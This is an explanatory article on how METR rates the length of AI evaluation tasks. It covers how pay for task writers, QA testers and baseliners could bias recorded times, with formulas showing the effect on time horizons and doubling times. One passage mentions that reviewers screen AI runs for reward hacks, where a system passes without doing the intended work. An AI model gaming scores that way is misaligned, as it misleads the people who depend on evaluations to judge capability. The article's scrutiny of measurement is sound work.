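# Conflicts of interest among the people who write and time AI evaluation tasks

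## How a task gets its difficulty rating, and where a personal stake can enter

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, usually with tasks or questions that people wrote. A score means little until someone has rated how hard those tasks are. Some ratings are judgments, such as "graduate level". Others are estimates of how long a skilled person needs to do the same work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, publishes the best-known measure based on time. Its *time horizon* is the human task length at which a fitted curve puts an AI system's chance of success at 50%.

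The people who write and rate tasks may have a personal stake in the rating. A *conflict of interest* is a stake, financial or other, that could sway a person's judgment on a matter that others trust them to judge fairly. Having one does not mean that the person is dishonest or that their judgment has been swayed. A careless task writer who has no stake in the rating may introduce larger errors than a scrupulous one who does. Licensing boards, expert panels and auditors faced this problem before AI evaluators did.

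Financial stakes are the easiest to spot, and the direction of the bias is usually clear. If people earn more for reporting longer times, any resulting error will be towards longer times. The effect of a stake in a belief or a cause is harder to predict. An AI system that solves a task recorded at eight hours is credited with eight hours of human work, so overestimated times make AI look more capable. That would suit someone who wants to warn the public about fast progress or to sell AI, but not someone who thinks AI is overrated.

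Who takes part can bias a result even if every participant is fair. If a project attracts only volunteers who already expect rapid progress, or only unusually quick engineers, its numbers can be skewed without anyone deliberately altering them. A form that asks each person to disclose their interests would not catch this, because the bias comes from the make-up of the group.

### From an idea to a recorded length

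*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's measure, lists an example task of eight hours. The task is to write custom code for a graphics processor to speed up a Python tool that tests trades on past data. The tool must keep all its functions, and the aim is to make it thirty times faster.

The *task writer*, who may be staff, a contractor or a volunteer, decides most of what makes such a task long or short: the instructions, the starting files, the scoring program and the target. A tenfold target would make the task shorter. The writer's gain depends on the arrangement. METR, for example, has run a bounty that paid more for longer tasks. A writer paid this way can design a task that takes longer, which doesn't harm the measurement, or can overstate the time. A less obvious option is to pad the task with tedious steps that take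 a person hours but are very easy for an AI system. The recorded length is then accurate, but the AI system still gets too much credit.

Someone other than the writer then tries the task to find faults, in what is called a *QA run* or playtest. The tester decides whether the task is sound, and the time they took may become its official length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists QA times among the substitutes for reliable human timings. A tester who works alongside the writer might hesitate to reject the task, or might overlook a confusing instruction that later slows others down.

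For most tasks, METR then pays people, called *baseliners*, to attempt the task under test conditions so that their times can be compared with an AI system's performance. Each timed attempt is a *baseline*. Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. But they set their own pace and decide when to give up, and hourly pay can give them a reason to work slowly. A task typically gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

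METR's staff decide how to combine those attempts. They take the geometric mean of the successful ones, which gives less weight to a single slow attempt. Four hours and sixteen hours combine to eight, where the ordinary average would be ten. According to METR (2026), a note by one of the paper's main authors, ordinary averages would raise the recorded times by about 25%. The staff leave out failed attempts, which made up nearly half of the baselines on the longer task sets in the original paper (286 of 558 succeeded). A failure after eight hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that, so leaving failures out probably makes recorded lengths too short, whereas hourly pay would tend to make them too long.

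If nobody attempted the task, or nobody succeeded, a METR researcher sets an *estimated time*, sometimes after consulting an expert. The researcher earns no fee for a high figure but works for the organisation that will publish the result, and may have a view on how it should come out. In the original paper, 21 of 169 tasks had researcher estimates. In the later, larger suite, the share was 29% of 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Most of the longest tasks have estimates rather than measured times. When METR (2026) announced the larger suite, it reported measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which matter most for the strongest AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, covers difficulty estimation and baselining in an appendix.

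### From AI attempts to a published horizon

The AI system now attempts the task. METR picks a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps, and tunes it on a small separate set of tasks. It then launches six runs per task, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers look for reward hacks, in which the system gets a passing score without doing the intended work, and can re-score a run. AI developers generally want high scores for their own models, and an evaluator may get more attention for a striking result. A reviewer who prefers one result would have some room to favor it when deciding what counts as a hack.

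METR's analysts turn the passes and failures into a time horizon by fitting this curve to each AI system:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the predicted chance that the system succeeds at a task, t is the task's recorded human length, h is the system's time horizon, and β is how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. For example, a system with a horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has a predicted success rate of 50% on a two-hour task, 80% on a 24-minute task and 23% on an eight-hour task. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely, giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The analysts then plot log h against each system's release date. The slope of the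 line gives the *doubling time*, the time it takes the horizon of the best AI systems to double.

The choice of tasks can also change METR's headline doubling time by a fifth, even if every task's length is estimated honestly. For its 2026 revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the human time for 26. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty because it updated the pool without rigid selection criteria.

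### Noise and bias

A conflict of interest is a worry because it can produce *bias*, which is error that leans one way. Adding more tasks of the same kind does not remove bias, whereas *noise*, which is error that scatters in both directions, tends to cancel out over many tasks.

Task lengths are noisy enough to hide a good deal of bias. In a later study of its modelling choices, METR calculated that 80% of single baselines fall within about three times the true length in either direction, and 80% of estimates within four times. If an estimator made every length 50% too long, no single estimate would look odd, because one honest estimate in five is already off by more than a factor of four. Given METR's figure for the spread of estimates, it would take about 27 tasks with both an estimate and a trustworthy time for the average error to be two standard errors from zero. METR has only five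 timed tasks of eight hours or more, too few to detect a bias of this size in estimates for tasks that long.

The two kinds of error also overlap more than their definitions suggest. The longest entries in a noisy list are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so noise alone can inflate the horizons of the strongest systems. METR tried to correct for this by adding extra noise, measuring the effect and extrapolating backwards. The correction reduced the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR considers that figure tentative and could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%. Overestimated times at the top of the range don't prove that anyone's interests influenced them.

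### What false lengths do to the trend

Suppose first that every recorded length is too long by the same factor k, so that the recorded length is t′ = k·t. Substituting t = t′/k into the formula gives

log h − log t = log(k·h) − log t′

The curve keeps its shape, with k·h in place of h, so every horizon comes out k times too long. The doubling time is unchanged, because if the true horizon doubles every D days, so does k times that horizon.

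The recorded trend reaches any given milestone too early by D·log₂k days, where D is the doubling time in days and k is the factor by which recorded horizons are too long. With a doubling time of 131 days and k = 1.5, the gap is 131 × 0.585, or about 77 days, whether the milestone is a one-day or a one-month horizon. Even a tenfold error, at the original paper's 207-day doubling time, shifts every date by a little under two years.

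ErnestScribbler (2026) found much the same pattern when reanalysing METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

Error that grows with task length is more serious. A simple way to represent it is t′ = c·t^γ, where c sets the overall scale and γ (gamma) sets how fast the error grows. If γ is 1, this is the uniform case again. Solving for log t and substituting gives

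β(log h − log t) = (β/γ)(log(c·h^γ) − log t′)

The recorded horizon is now c·h^γ. Each time the true horizon doubles, the recorded one grows by a factor of 2^γ, so the recorded doubling time is D/γ. If the recorded doubling time is 131 days and γ = 1.1, the true doubling time is 131 × 1.1, or about 144 days.

Even with a γ of only 1.1, taking lengths in minutes and c = 1, a ten-minute task is recorded as 12.6 minutes, an hour as an hour and a half, and eight hours as nearly fifteen. The error in forecast dates also keeps growing. A recorded horizon of 320 minutes, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, would really be 189 minutes. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) would come 651 days later on the recorded trend and 825 days later on the true one.

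Bias can also make progress look slower than it is. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger baseliners had taken the harder tasks. If they had, long tasks would look too short. With γ = 0.9, the true doubling time would be 118 days, which is shorter than the chart implies.

The power law is a simplification, since real errors differ from task to task and may jump where estimates replace baselines. The formula is itself approximate. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs again. Counting doublings is enough for a rough check. METR argues in its note that error tied to task length would barely affect the long-run trend, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If the longest tasks are recorded at twice their true length, one of those doublings is false and the doubling time is off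 by about 8%. The same note includes an objection from Tom Cunningham, a METR colleague, that most of the longer tasks lack baselines, so a systematic error there could mislead people about how far progress sped up in 2025. The arithmetic supports his objection, because there are only 6.5 recorded doublings from an early GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes to Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. Removing one would raise the doubling time from 131 days to about 155. An error of that size would not stand out, because METR's own 95% interval runs from 107 to 161 days.

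Kwa and colleagues may have found a real case. They applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems from open-source projects, for which annotators had estimated the times. They found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated how long METR's contractors needed for the easiest problems, which steepens the trend. This error could explain the whole gap only if γ were about 2, so other differences between the task sets probably contributed. Nothing suggests that the annotators had a stake in the answer.

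### Who relies on these numbers

Kwa and colleagues point out that many frontier AI developers have committed to using capability measures to decide what safeguards their systems need. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes company heads who have radically changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments. Foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes METR's chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped catalyse calls for a slowdown, including from US Senator Bernie Sanders. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* recounts that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group's forecast is sensitive to how quickly the time horizon's growth accelerates. According to METR, changing that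 one parameter can move the forecast arrival of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

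## METR's task bounty, which paid more for longer tasks

From the winter of 2023–24 until November 2024, METR offered cash to anyone for building good evaluation tasks, and it paid more for tasks that would take a professional longer. METR could also use a task's length as data in its measurements of AI, so the people who helped produce that figure had a financial stake in its being high.

METR had sensible reasons to pay more for longer tasks, which take more work to build and were the ones it wanted most. In *Bounty*, its original call for submissions, METR asked for tasks of at least six hours and hoped for some of more than twenty. It published its time horizon measure only in March 2025, four months after the bounty closed, so contributors could hardly have foreseen how much would depend on their task times.

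### The terms

In its task development guide, METR promised at least $300 for each hour it estimated a professional would need. A good ten-hour task earned about $3,000, and METR could add up to 50% if the task was unusually original, relevant to serious threats or easy to run. Contributors might also be credited in the documentation and move faster through METR's hiring process. METR reported paying out more than $100,000, enough for about 33 ten-hour tasks at $300 an hour. It stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024, according to an update in the guide's *Introduction*.

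METR did not pay for time spent waiting for a computer, such as an hour for a model to train. It could also pay a reduced rate for steps that nobody had tested and for steps that repeated earlier ones. Repeating steps is an easy way to lengthen a task, and the reduced rate removed some of the reward for doing so.

Most submissions needed a QA run, and the task writer had to find the tester. METR's *Quality Assurance* required the tester to be someone other than the writer, to know nothing about the solution beyond the task's instructions, and to have reasonable skill in the field. For a software task, that meant at least a few years of programming. Writer and tester could split the bounty however they liked, and one reader commented on the original call offering to test other people's tasks for a share. The writer therefore chose the person who timed the task, and both could be paid from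 a bounty that increased with that time.

METR waived the full run for tasks that already had supporting evidence. For example, someone who adapted a homework assignment they had completed could document how long it took them and check that the software worked. For tasks too long to test in full, METR accepted an "expedited" run, in which the tester read the instructions, explored the files and tools, and described how they would approach the problem. The task's writer could supply hints or partial solutions to speed this up. The tester then estimated how long the whole task would have taken them.

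### What five extra hours were worth

Suppose a task takes ten hours but the tester reports fifteen. If METR accepts the figure, the payment rises from $3,000 to $4,500 without a bonus, or from $4,500 to $6,750 with the full bonus. A tester who receives half the payment would earn an extra $750 to $1,125.

If METR rejects any submission it finds to be exaggerated, a pair who report k times the true length earn more on average than they would by reporting the true length, as long as the chance of detection is below 1 − 1/k. That threshold is one in three for reporting fifteen hours instead of ten, and one in two for doubling the time. The calculation leaves out the contributors' reputations, their hopes of a job at METR and most people's dislike of lying, so it shows only how likely the checks had to be to catch exaggeration if money were the sole consideration.

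As a check, METR required testers to run a timer, pause it for breaks, and log their progress about every 30 minutes. On programming tasks, they also saved versions of their code (commits) as they went and put the identifier of the latest one in each log entry. To invent fifteen hours of work, a tester would have needed about thirty plausible log entries and, on programming tasks, a plausible code history that matched them. The records offer much less protection against a tester who works slowly or leaves the timer running while thinking about something else.

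METR also reviewed tasks at more than one stage. It encouraged writers to send in a plan before they built anything, and METR's *Specification* lists time and cost estimates among the things a plan might include. METR set the number of hours used for payment at its own discretion, based on the submitted QA run, a run of its own, or both. It had a reason to question high figures, since every extra hour cost it at least $300. METR does not state in the guide how often it made its own run or cut a submitted time, so an outsider can't tell how strong this check was in practice.

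The evidence of how long a task took was weakest for the tasks that paid most. A thirty-hour task would pay $9,000 and might also qualify for an expedited run, which would leave METR with a log of a partial, assisted attempt and a guess at the time needed for the rest. The rule about untested steps did not solve this problem, because METR would pay the full rate for parts that an expedited run had shown to work, and a step that works can still take half as long as the tester guessed.

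Under the earlier terms, payment did not depend on how long the tester took. In February 2024 METR offered three times the estimated cost of hiring a person to do the task, which for an engineer on $100 an hour comes to the same $300 an hour. But METR told writers the amount when it approved their specification, before the final task existed. A writer could still gain from a high estimate in the specification, but neither the writer nor the tester could gain from a slow QA run. The later guide tied payment to better evidence of task length, but it gave the people who supplied that evidence a financial stake in it. For this reason, professional rules forbid auditors from charging fees that depend on their findings.

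Anyone who compared QA times with baselines to measure the effect of the payment would have to allow for two differences in METR's instructions. METR told testers to work at a normal pace but asks baseliners to go as fast as they can, which would make honest QA times longer. It also encouraged testers to use AI tools, which would make QA times shorter.

### A contributor's doubts

In *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a writer who goes by abstractapplic recalls building one task in April 2024 for HCAST, METR's main collection of software tasks. No baseliner ever completed it, so METR knew the task was hard to finish in the time allowed. But METR's main source for the task's actual length was the number of hours reported by the contributor's own playtester, and both the contributor and the playtester earned more if that number was higher.

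abstractapplic is sure of having been honest and has great trust in the playtester, but remained "disquieted by the financial incentive for contractors and subcontractors to exaggerate or lie". This is a complaint about a conflict of interest, from someone who had one, and it contains no allegation that anybody gave in to it.

The contributor also noticed that METR's published data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. At least one of those figures must be wrong, but that doesn't mean anyone inflated it. METR later found that its estimates typically have errors so large that two independent estimates of equally long tasks would differ by at least this much, a factor of 1.8, about two-thirds of the time. A tester who did the easy version first might also have been quicker on the hard one. The figures are better evidence that nobody compared the two estimates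 than that the payment distorted either.

To test whether such estimates mattered, abstractapplic rebuilt METR's analysis and ran it without the estimated tasks. The trend hardly changed. Both versions projected that AI systems would reach month-long tasks before 2030 when fitted to all the models, and before 2028 when fitted only to those since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024.

The contributor had expected a bigger change and offered two tentative explanations. METR's staff might have been very good at correcting the bias in what contributors told them, or most of the estimated tasks might have been so hard that no AI system ever solved them, so their exact length would barely affect the fitted curves. The 18-hour easy version counts against the first explanation, at least for that task, since anyone carefully adjusting the two figures would probably have noticed the problem. The original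 suite also had few estimates to remove, only about one task in eight, which limited the change.

Members of the METR team replied in the comments, mostly about a separate reanalysis by abstractapplic. That reanalysis used only tasks METR had never made public, and its projected date for AI completing month-long tasks was later, in 2039. One METR member pointed out that this filter also removed METR's shortest tasks, without which the trend before 2023 disappears. Abstractapplic agreed, restored those tasks, and got a date of mid-2030.

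One METR author, discussing the estimated task times, wished that every task had a baseline but doubted that METR would get them before it moved on to a different approach. The team had already spent more than $150,000 on baselining, in addition to the bounty. Another author said the team was most confident that an exponential trend exists, then in the doubling time, then in the exact horizons, and least confident that any of it carries over to ordinary software work. Neither addressed how METR had paid for the QA runs. Overstated hours would most affect the exact horizons, about which METR was already cautious.

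### When AI systems reached the estimated tasks

abstractapplic warned in a footnote that errors in the estimates might matter more for the following year's AI systems. At the time, the best systems had horizons of around an hour. The fitting procedure adjusts a system's horizon according to the gap between its actual and its predicted success rate on each task. For a system with a one-hour horizon and a β of 0.86, the formula predicts 12% success on a task recorded at ten hours and 9% if the record is fifteen. The false five hours shift the prediction by three percentage points. For a system with a twelve-hour horizon, they shift it by nine, from 54% to 45%. Such a system also solves many of the long tasks, so the recorded lengths of those tasks largely decide where its horizon falls.

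Claude Opus 4.6 reached a measured horizon of about twelve hours in February 2026. By then METR had moved to Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite released that January. It has 157 tasks from HCAST, 66 very short ones that METR's researchers made for the original paper, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. All 73 added tasks came from HCAST and passed METR's quality checks after the original paper.

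The additions made METR more reliant on estimates for the lengths of its longest tasks. Among tasks of eight hours or more, it used estimates for eight of 14 in the original suite and 26 of 31 in the new one. METR has not said how many of those 26 tasks came through the bounty, or how many of their estimated lengths are based on a paid tester's report.

Adding these tasks also made METR's results look more precise. The upper limit of the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly sampling its tasks and runs at random, and it treats each recorded length as exact. Adding eighteen tasks with estimated lengths will therefore narrow the interval even if all eighteen estimates are too long by the same proportion. When ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by only 14%, but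 a shared error of similar size moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

METR's staff have acknowledged this weakness. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR before writing *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, declined there to take the twelve-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, partly because the human times for long tasks are more often "guesstimated". The figure's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite.

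The earlier reassurance holds up better for the trend than for the horizons. But Tom Cunningham's objection about the 2025 speed-up, which METR reported in its note on limitations, has become more serious, because 84% of the longest tasks now have estimated lengths, compared with 57% in the original suite. METR put the doubling time since the start of 2024 at 89 days in the new suite, compared with 196 days for the whole period since 2019.

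By a rough calculation, contributors who padded their hours by half would have exaggerated the speed-up, but this would explain only part of that difference. The recorded horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is six doublings in about a year and a half. If the later figure were 50% too high and the earlier one correct, the horizon would really have doubled about 5.4 times, and the doubling time would be 99 days instead of the recorded 89. The acceleration would disappear only if the recorded horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 were about nine times too long.

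### METR's analysis of noise in task lengths

In March 2026 METR tried to measure how inaccurate its task lengths were. To check its estimates, it used tasks that had both an estimated length and at least one successful baseline. Each estimate was made before the baseline, so the estimator could not have copied the baseline time. METR treated the baseline times as correct and measured how far the estimates fell from them. The fourfold range for 80% of estimates comes from this comparison.

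METR described the errors with a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the error follows a bell curve. The standard deviation was 1.05 for estimates and 0.78 for single baselines. Averaging several baselines of the same task reduces the baseline error, but estimated tasks have no baselines to average.

METR first tested the effect of long estimates by capping every task length at eight hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR took as a sign that wildly excessive estimates had not caused the long horizons.

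The test is fairly informative about padding at the top of the suite. A task recorded as twelve hours becomes eight, which is the right correction if the original was 50% too long, and tasks above twelve hours get a larger cut. But the cap does nothing for shorter tasks. About 66 tasks in the suite have estimated lengths, going by the 29% share that Nguyen and Fithian reported, so roughly 40 of them are below eight hours and stayed as they were. A two-hour task recorded as six would still count as six, as METR noted. The cap also makes eight hours the longest task length in the data, so a horizon of ten hours is an extrapolation from the shape of the curve.

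METR's other test was the noise correction that brought Claude Opus 4.6 down to 7 hours 38 minutes, using a technique called SIMEX. METR took the recorded lengths, multiplied them by random errors, refitted the curve, and repeated this 200 times at each of several noise levels. It fitted a smooth relation between the amount of added noise, λ, and the resulting horizon:

horizon with added noise = recorded horizon × e^(bλ)

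Here λ = 1 means adding as much noise as METR believes the data already contain, and b measures how strongly the horizon responds. Setting λ to −1 estimates what the horizon would be without noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's published figures imply a b of about 0.45. Doubling the noise would then raise the horizon by 57% on average, and removing it would lower the horizon by 36%.

Results varied widely around that average. In METR's simulations, the added noise sometimes left the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. The corrected horizon also depended on the choice of curve and tasks. With METR's standard curve and only the private tasks, it was 5 hours 20 minutes. For models before Claude Opus 4.5, the correction did not substantially change the 50% horizon. This fits the contributor's second explanation, that errors in the longest tasks were harmless while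 AI systems could not solve them.

### Why this analysis would miss a shared bias

The SIMEX correction removes the effect of random errors in the time estimates. METR assumed that the errors, measured in logarithms, centre on zero, so that an estimate is as likely to be too short as too long. If pay led contributors to report longer times, the errors would centre above zero, and the procedure would not detect this.

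If every length in the suite were 50% too long, each simulated dataset and every horizon that METR fits to it would also be 50% too long. The ratio between the noisy horizons and the original one would not change, so neither would b. SIMEX would still return 7 hours 38 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, when the right answer would be 5 hours 5 minutes. If only the estimated tasks were inflated, the arithmetic would be less simple, but the correction still could not detect whether the estimates tended to be too long or too short.

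A shared bias could be mistaken for noise. If METR calculated its figure of 1.05 as the typical distance from zero rather than from the average error, the figure would include any shared overestimate. A uniform 50% exaggeration would account for only 15% of the total variance, so removing it would leave the spread nearly unchanged.

METR's comparison data could partly answer the question. For each task with both an estimate and a baseline time, one would divide the estimate by the baseline and take the logarithm. METR reported the spread of these values, which measures noise, but not their average, which measures shared bias. An average near zero would be good evidence against general inflation in the tasks covered. An average clearly above zero would mean that the estimates were too long compared with the baselines, though it would not show why.

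The result would be least certain for the long tasks. Only five of them have baselines, and with a standard deviation of 1.05, a shared error would be detectable at two standard errors only if it exceeded a factor of about 2.6. If METR obtained baselines for the other 26, this threshold would fall to about 1.5.

The comparison also leaves out tasks that nobody finished, because they have no baseline time, and these are the tasks for which METR relies most on estimates. According to abstractapplic, METR mostly stopped baseliners at around eight hours. If a task takes most people ten hours, only the fastest attempts will produce a usable time, and an accurate estimate of ten hours would then look too high.

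To separate the effect of the payment from other causes, METR could compare estimates that drew on a bounty tester's hours with estimates by people who had no financial stake in them, and see which group exceeded the baselines by more. To detect a 50% difference between the groups, it would need about 54 tasks in each, far more than the number of long tasks it has. It could get some information with less work by having someone with no share in the bounty repeat a random sample of the runs in the old QA logs.

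### Since the bounty closed

METR has kept the bounty closed but still pays outsiders to build tasks. *Pausing the Bounty* invited people to contact METR about contract work on task development. It gave no reason for the pause. It also gave no rates for the new work, so it is unclear whether contractors still earn more for longer tasks. A flat fee, or an hourly wage for building the task, would remove the direct reward for a high estimate of the task's length.

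METR has also begun to report on newer evaluations. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues covers public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, which its title describes as "getting harder to measure". The bounty tasks remain useful as long as AI systems sometimes fail them, and METR can still have them timed again by people whose pay does not depend on the result.

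## Paying people by the hour to measure how long tasks take

METR paid its baseliners by the hour, so working slowly earned them more and made tasks look longer. In a critique of METR's chart published in Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that this inflated the times despite METR's bonuses for speed. But METR writes in its own paper that the scheme rewarded people for guessing or giving up early, and that counting only successful attempts makes long tasks look shorter than they are.

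### The baseliners and their pay

The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks, so they may have shared the staff's views on AI. According to METR's paper on HCAST, as quoted by Witkin, 140 people made 563 attempts, about four each.

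METR recorded the baseliners' screens and audio so reviewers could catch cheating, and discarded attempts with problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successes from about 460 attempts at HCAST tasks, a success rate of 62%. The rate was 51% with the RE-Bench attempts included.

The recruitment notice, METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour, and possibly more for very skilled people. METR had recently raised the rate, and the HCAST paper gives a range of $50 to $100. Applicants did not need credentials, but they had to do well on a paid sample task. The bonuses depended on *a*, the average number of hours that baseliners took to finish the task:

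- A successful baseliner received $50 × a.
- The fastest successful baseliner received a further $100 × a. On tasks with a continuous score, this bonus went to the highest scorer instead.
- If nobody succeeded, METR split the second bonus evenly among everyone who had tried.

On a task averaging four hours, someone who succeeded in exactly four hours earned $400 in wages and a $200 bonus. If the fastest person took three hours, they earned $900, which is $300 more for one hour less of work.

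### When an extra hour pays

Witkin objects that only one person per task could win the speed bonus, and that everyone else would still have earned more by going slowly.

On the four-hour task, the speed bonus is $400 and an extra hour earns $100, so stalling for an hour is worthwhile only if it lowers the baseliner's chance at the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. If four equally quick people attempt the task, each starts with a 25% chance, which is worth $100. One of them who stalls for an hour at worst breaks even, and a second hour leaves them at least $100 ahead. Someone who expects to be the fastest might have a 60% chance, worth $240. If stalling meant losing that chance altogether, they would have to stall for more than 2.4 hours to come out ahead.

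Witkin is therefore right that the speed bonus was too small to deter a typical baseliner from stalling, if this task was the only work on offer. If other paid tasks were waiting, stalling would gain nothing, because an hour spent on the next task would also earn $100 and bring a chance of further bonuses. The notice asked for at least 16 hours of work before the end of January, but baseliners made an average of four attempts each, which suggests that many did not work through a long queue. It is unclear whether METR had no more suitable tasks for them or they chose to stop.

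Two other features of the scheme limited stalling. The recordings would have exposed someone who left the timer running and did nothing, though not someone who checked their work more than necessary. METR also paid for at most eight hours per task, so a baseliner could add only one paid hour to a seven-hour task, though they could still double the length of a one-hour task.

### When giving up pays

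METR wanted as many successful attempts as possible. As a result, Kwa and colleagues write, its payment scheme gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up, and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR also encouraged them to abandon tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time.

Leaving out the speed bonus, a person who spends the average time on a task can expect to earn

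100 + 50p dollars per hour

where p is their chance of success. The length of the task cancels out, because the success bonus grows in proportion to it. An eight-hour task with a 20% chance of success pays about $110 an hour, and a one-hour task with a 90% chance pays about $145. Suppose a baseliner realises after an hour that the long task is going badly. The remaining seven hours are worth $780 if they carry on and $1,015 if they switch to easy one-hour tasks, so quitting earns them an extra $235.

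The speed bonus doesn't change which task pays better. METR paid it on every task, either to the fastest person or, if everyone failed, in equal shares to all of them. Each of four equally good baseliners could therefore expect a quarter of it, which adds $25 an hour to both kinds of task. Splitting the bonus gives some protection to people who attempt a task that may be impossible, but as the notice is worded, someone who quits after an hour gets the same share as someone who works all day.

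Baseliners can also earn more by guessing, for similar reasons. Suppose a baseliner on the four-hour task has an answer that may be right. An hour spent checking it earns $100, plus $200 times the increase in the chance of success. An hour on an easy new task is worth $145, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by more than 22.5 percentage points. METR's data includes correct guesses as short times, while wrong guesses are dropped as failures.

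Whether a baseliner gains by stalling or by quitting therefore depends mostly on what other work is available. Someone with no other tasks earns more by stalling and loses wages by quitting, while the reverse is true for someone with plenty of easier tasks. The two criticisms can't both fully apply to the same person at the same time, although METR's pool may have included people in both positions.

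There is a little more evidence of quitting than of stalling. When METR's staff reviewed attempts, they saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues also watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the sample, people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things like how to set up a network connection. Witkin calls this strong evidence that the baselines are inflated. The recorded times do include more than the task itself, but honest people would have to read the instructions under any pay scheme.

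### What happens when only successes count

Early quitting affects a task's recorded length because METR leaves out failed attempts. David Rein, a METR researcher, explained the choice to podcast host Daniel Filan in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Rein agreed that a competent person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but thought METR would need more attempts per task to use that evidence well. Kwa and colleagues add that many people failed for reasons that would not apply to an AI system, such as boredom or lack of the right expertise.

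The choice to count only the times of successful attempts also reflects what METR wants to measure. Filan worried that these times would hide differences in difficulty. For people who know how, solving a simple differential equation may take no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers, though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to separate expertise from length and to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires.

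Even on that definition, leaving out failed attempts lowers the measured length of long tasks. The table below shows by how much, assuming that people's times vary as much as METR (2026) estimated for single baselines (a standard deviation of 0.78 in the logarithm of time) and that anyone who hasn't finished after eight hours stops.

| Typical time without a limit | Share who finish within 8 hours | Length recorded from successes |
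|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | over 99% | 1.0 hour |
| 4 hours | 81% | 3.1 hours |
| 8 hours | 50% | 4.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 19% | 5.2 hours |

The 16-hour task appears only slightly longer than the eight-hour one because only unusually fast people finish either. If people quit before the limit because easier work pays better, the recorded times will generally be shorter still. These short times make progress look slower than it is, since an AI system that advances from eight-hour to 16-hour tasks gets credit for less than an hour of improvement. Kwa and colleagues also think METR may be underestimating the pace of improvement, and they have less confidence in the lengths of longer tasks, where often fewer than half of baseliners succeeded.

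*Survival analysis*, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study before its end, would make use of the failures. It treats a person who stopped after four hours as evidence that the task would have taken them more than four. The analyst looks for the typical time that makes the whole set of attempts most likely, by maximising

L = ∏ f(tᵢ) × ∏ (1 − F(cⱼ))

The first product covers the successes, where tᵢ is each person's time and f(tᵢ) is how likely that time is. The second covers the failures, where cⱼ is the time at which each person stopped and 1 − F(cⱼ) is the probability of needing longer than that.

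Suppose two baseliners finish in three and five hours, a third quits after four hours, and a fourth is still working at the eight-hour limit. METR's method would give 3.9 hours. Survival analysis, with the same spread as in the table, gives about 6.7 hours.

That figure is only right if the people who stopped had the same chance of finishing as those still working then. That may be true of someone who leaves to take a phone call, but a person who leaves because they are stuck would probably have needed longer than those who kept going. People who lack the expertise for the task arguably shouldn't count at all, in which case 6.7 hours is too long. To distinguish these cases, METR would need to record why people stopped, which the screen recordings might partly show.

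How METR averages the successful times matters less. Given the spread of 0.78, replacing the geometric mean with an ordinary average should lengthen the estimate for a task with four successful baselines by 26%, since e^(0.78²/2 × 3/4) is 1.26. This is very close to METR's own figure of 25%. Kwa and colleagues preferred the geometric mean because it better predicts which tasks AI systems can solve.

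The geometric mean reduces the influence of one slow worker but does not correct for an incentive that everyone shares. If one of four baseliners takes twice as long as the others, the geometric mean rises by 19% and the ordinary average by 25%. If all four take twice as long as they need, both averages double. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student who analysed METR's individual attempts, found that a long tail of very slow times remains even after taking logarithms. Either a few people stalling or a few getting stuck could produce such a tail.

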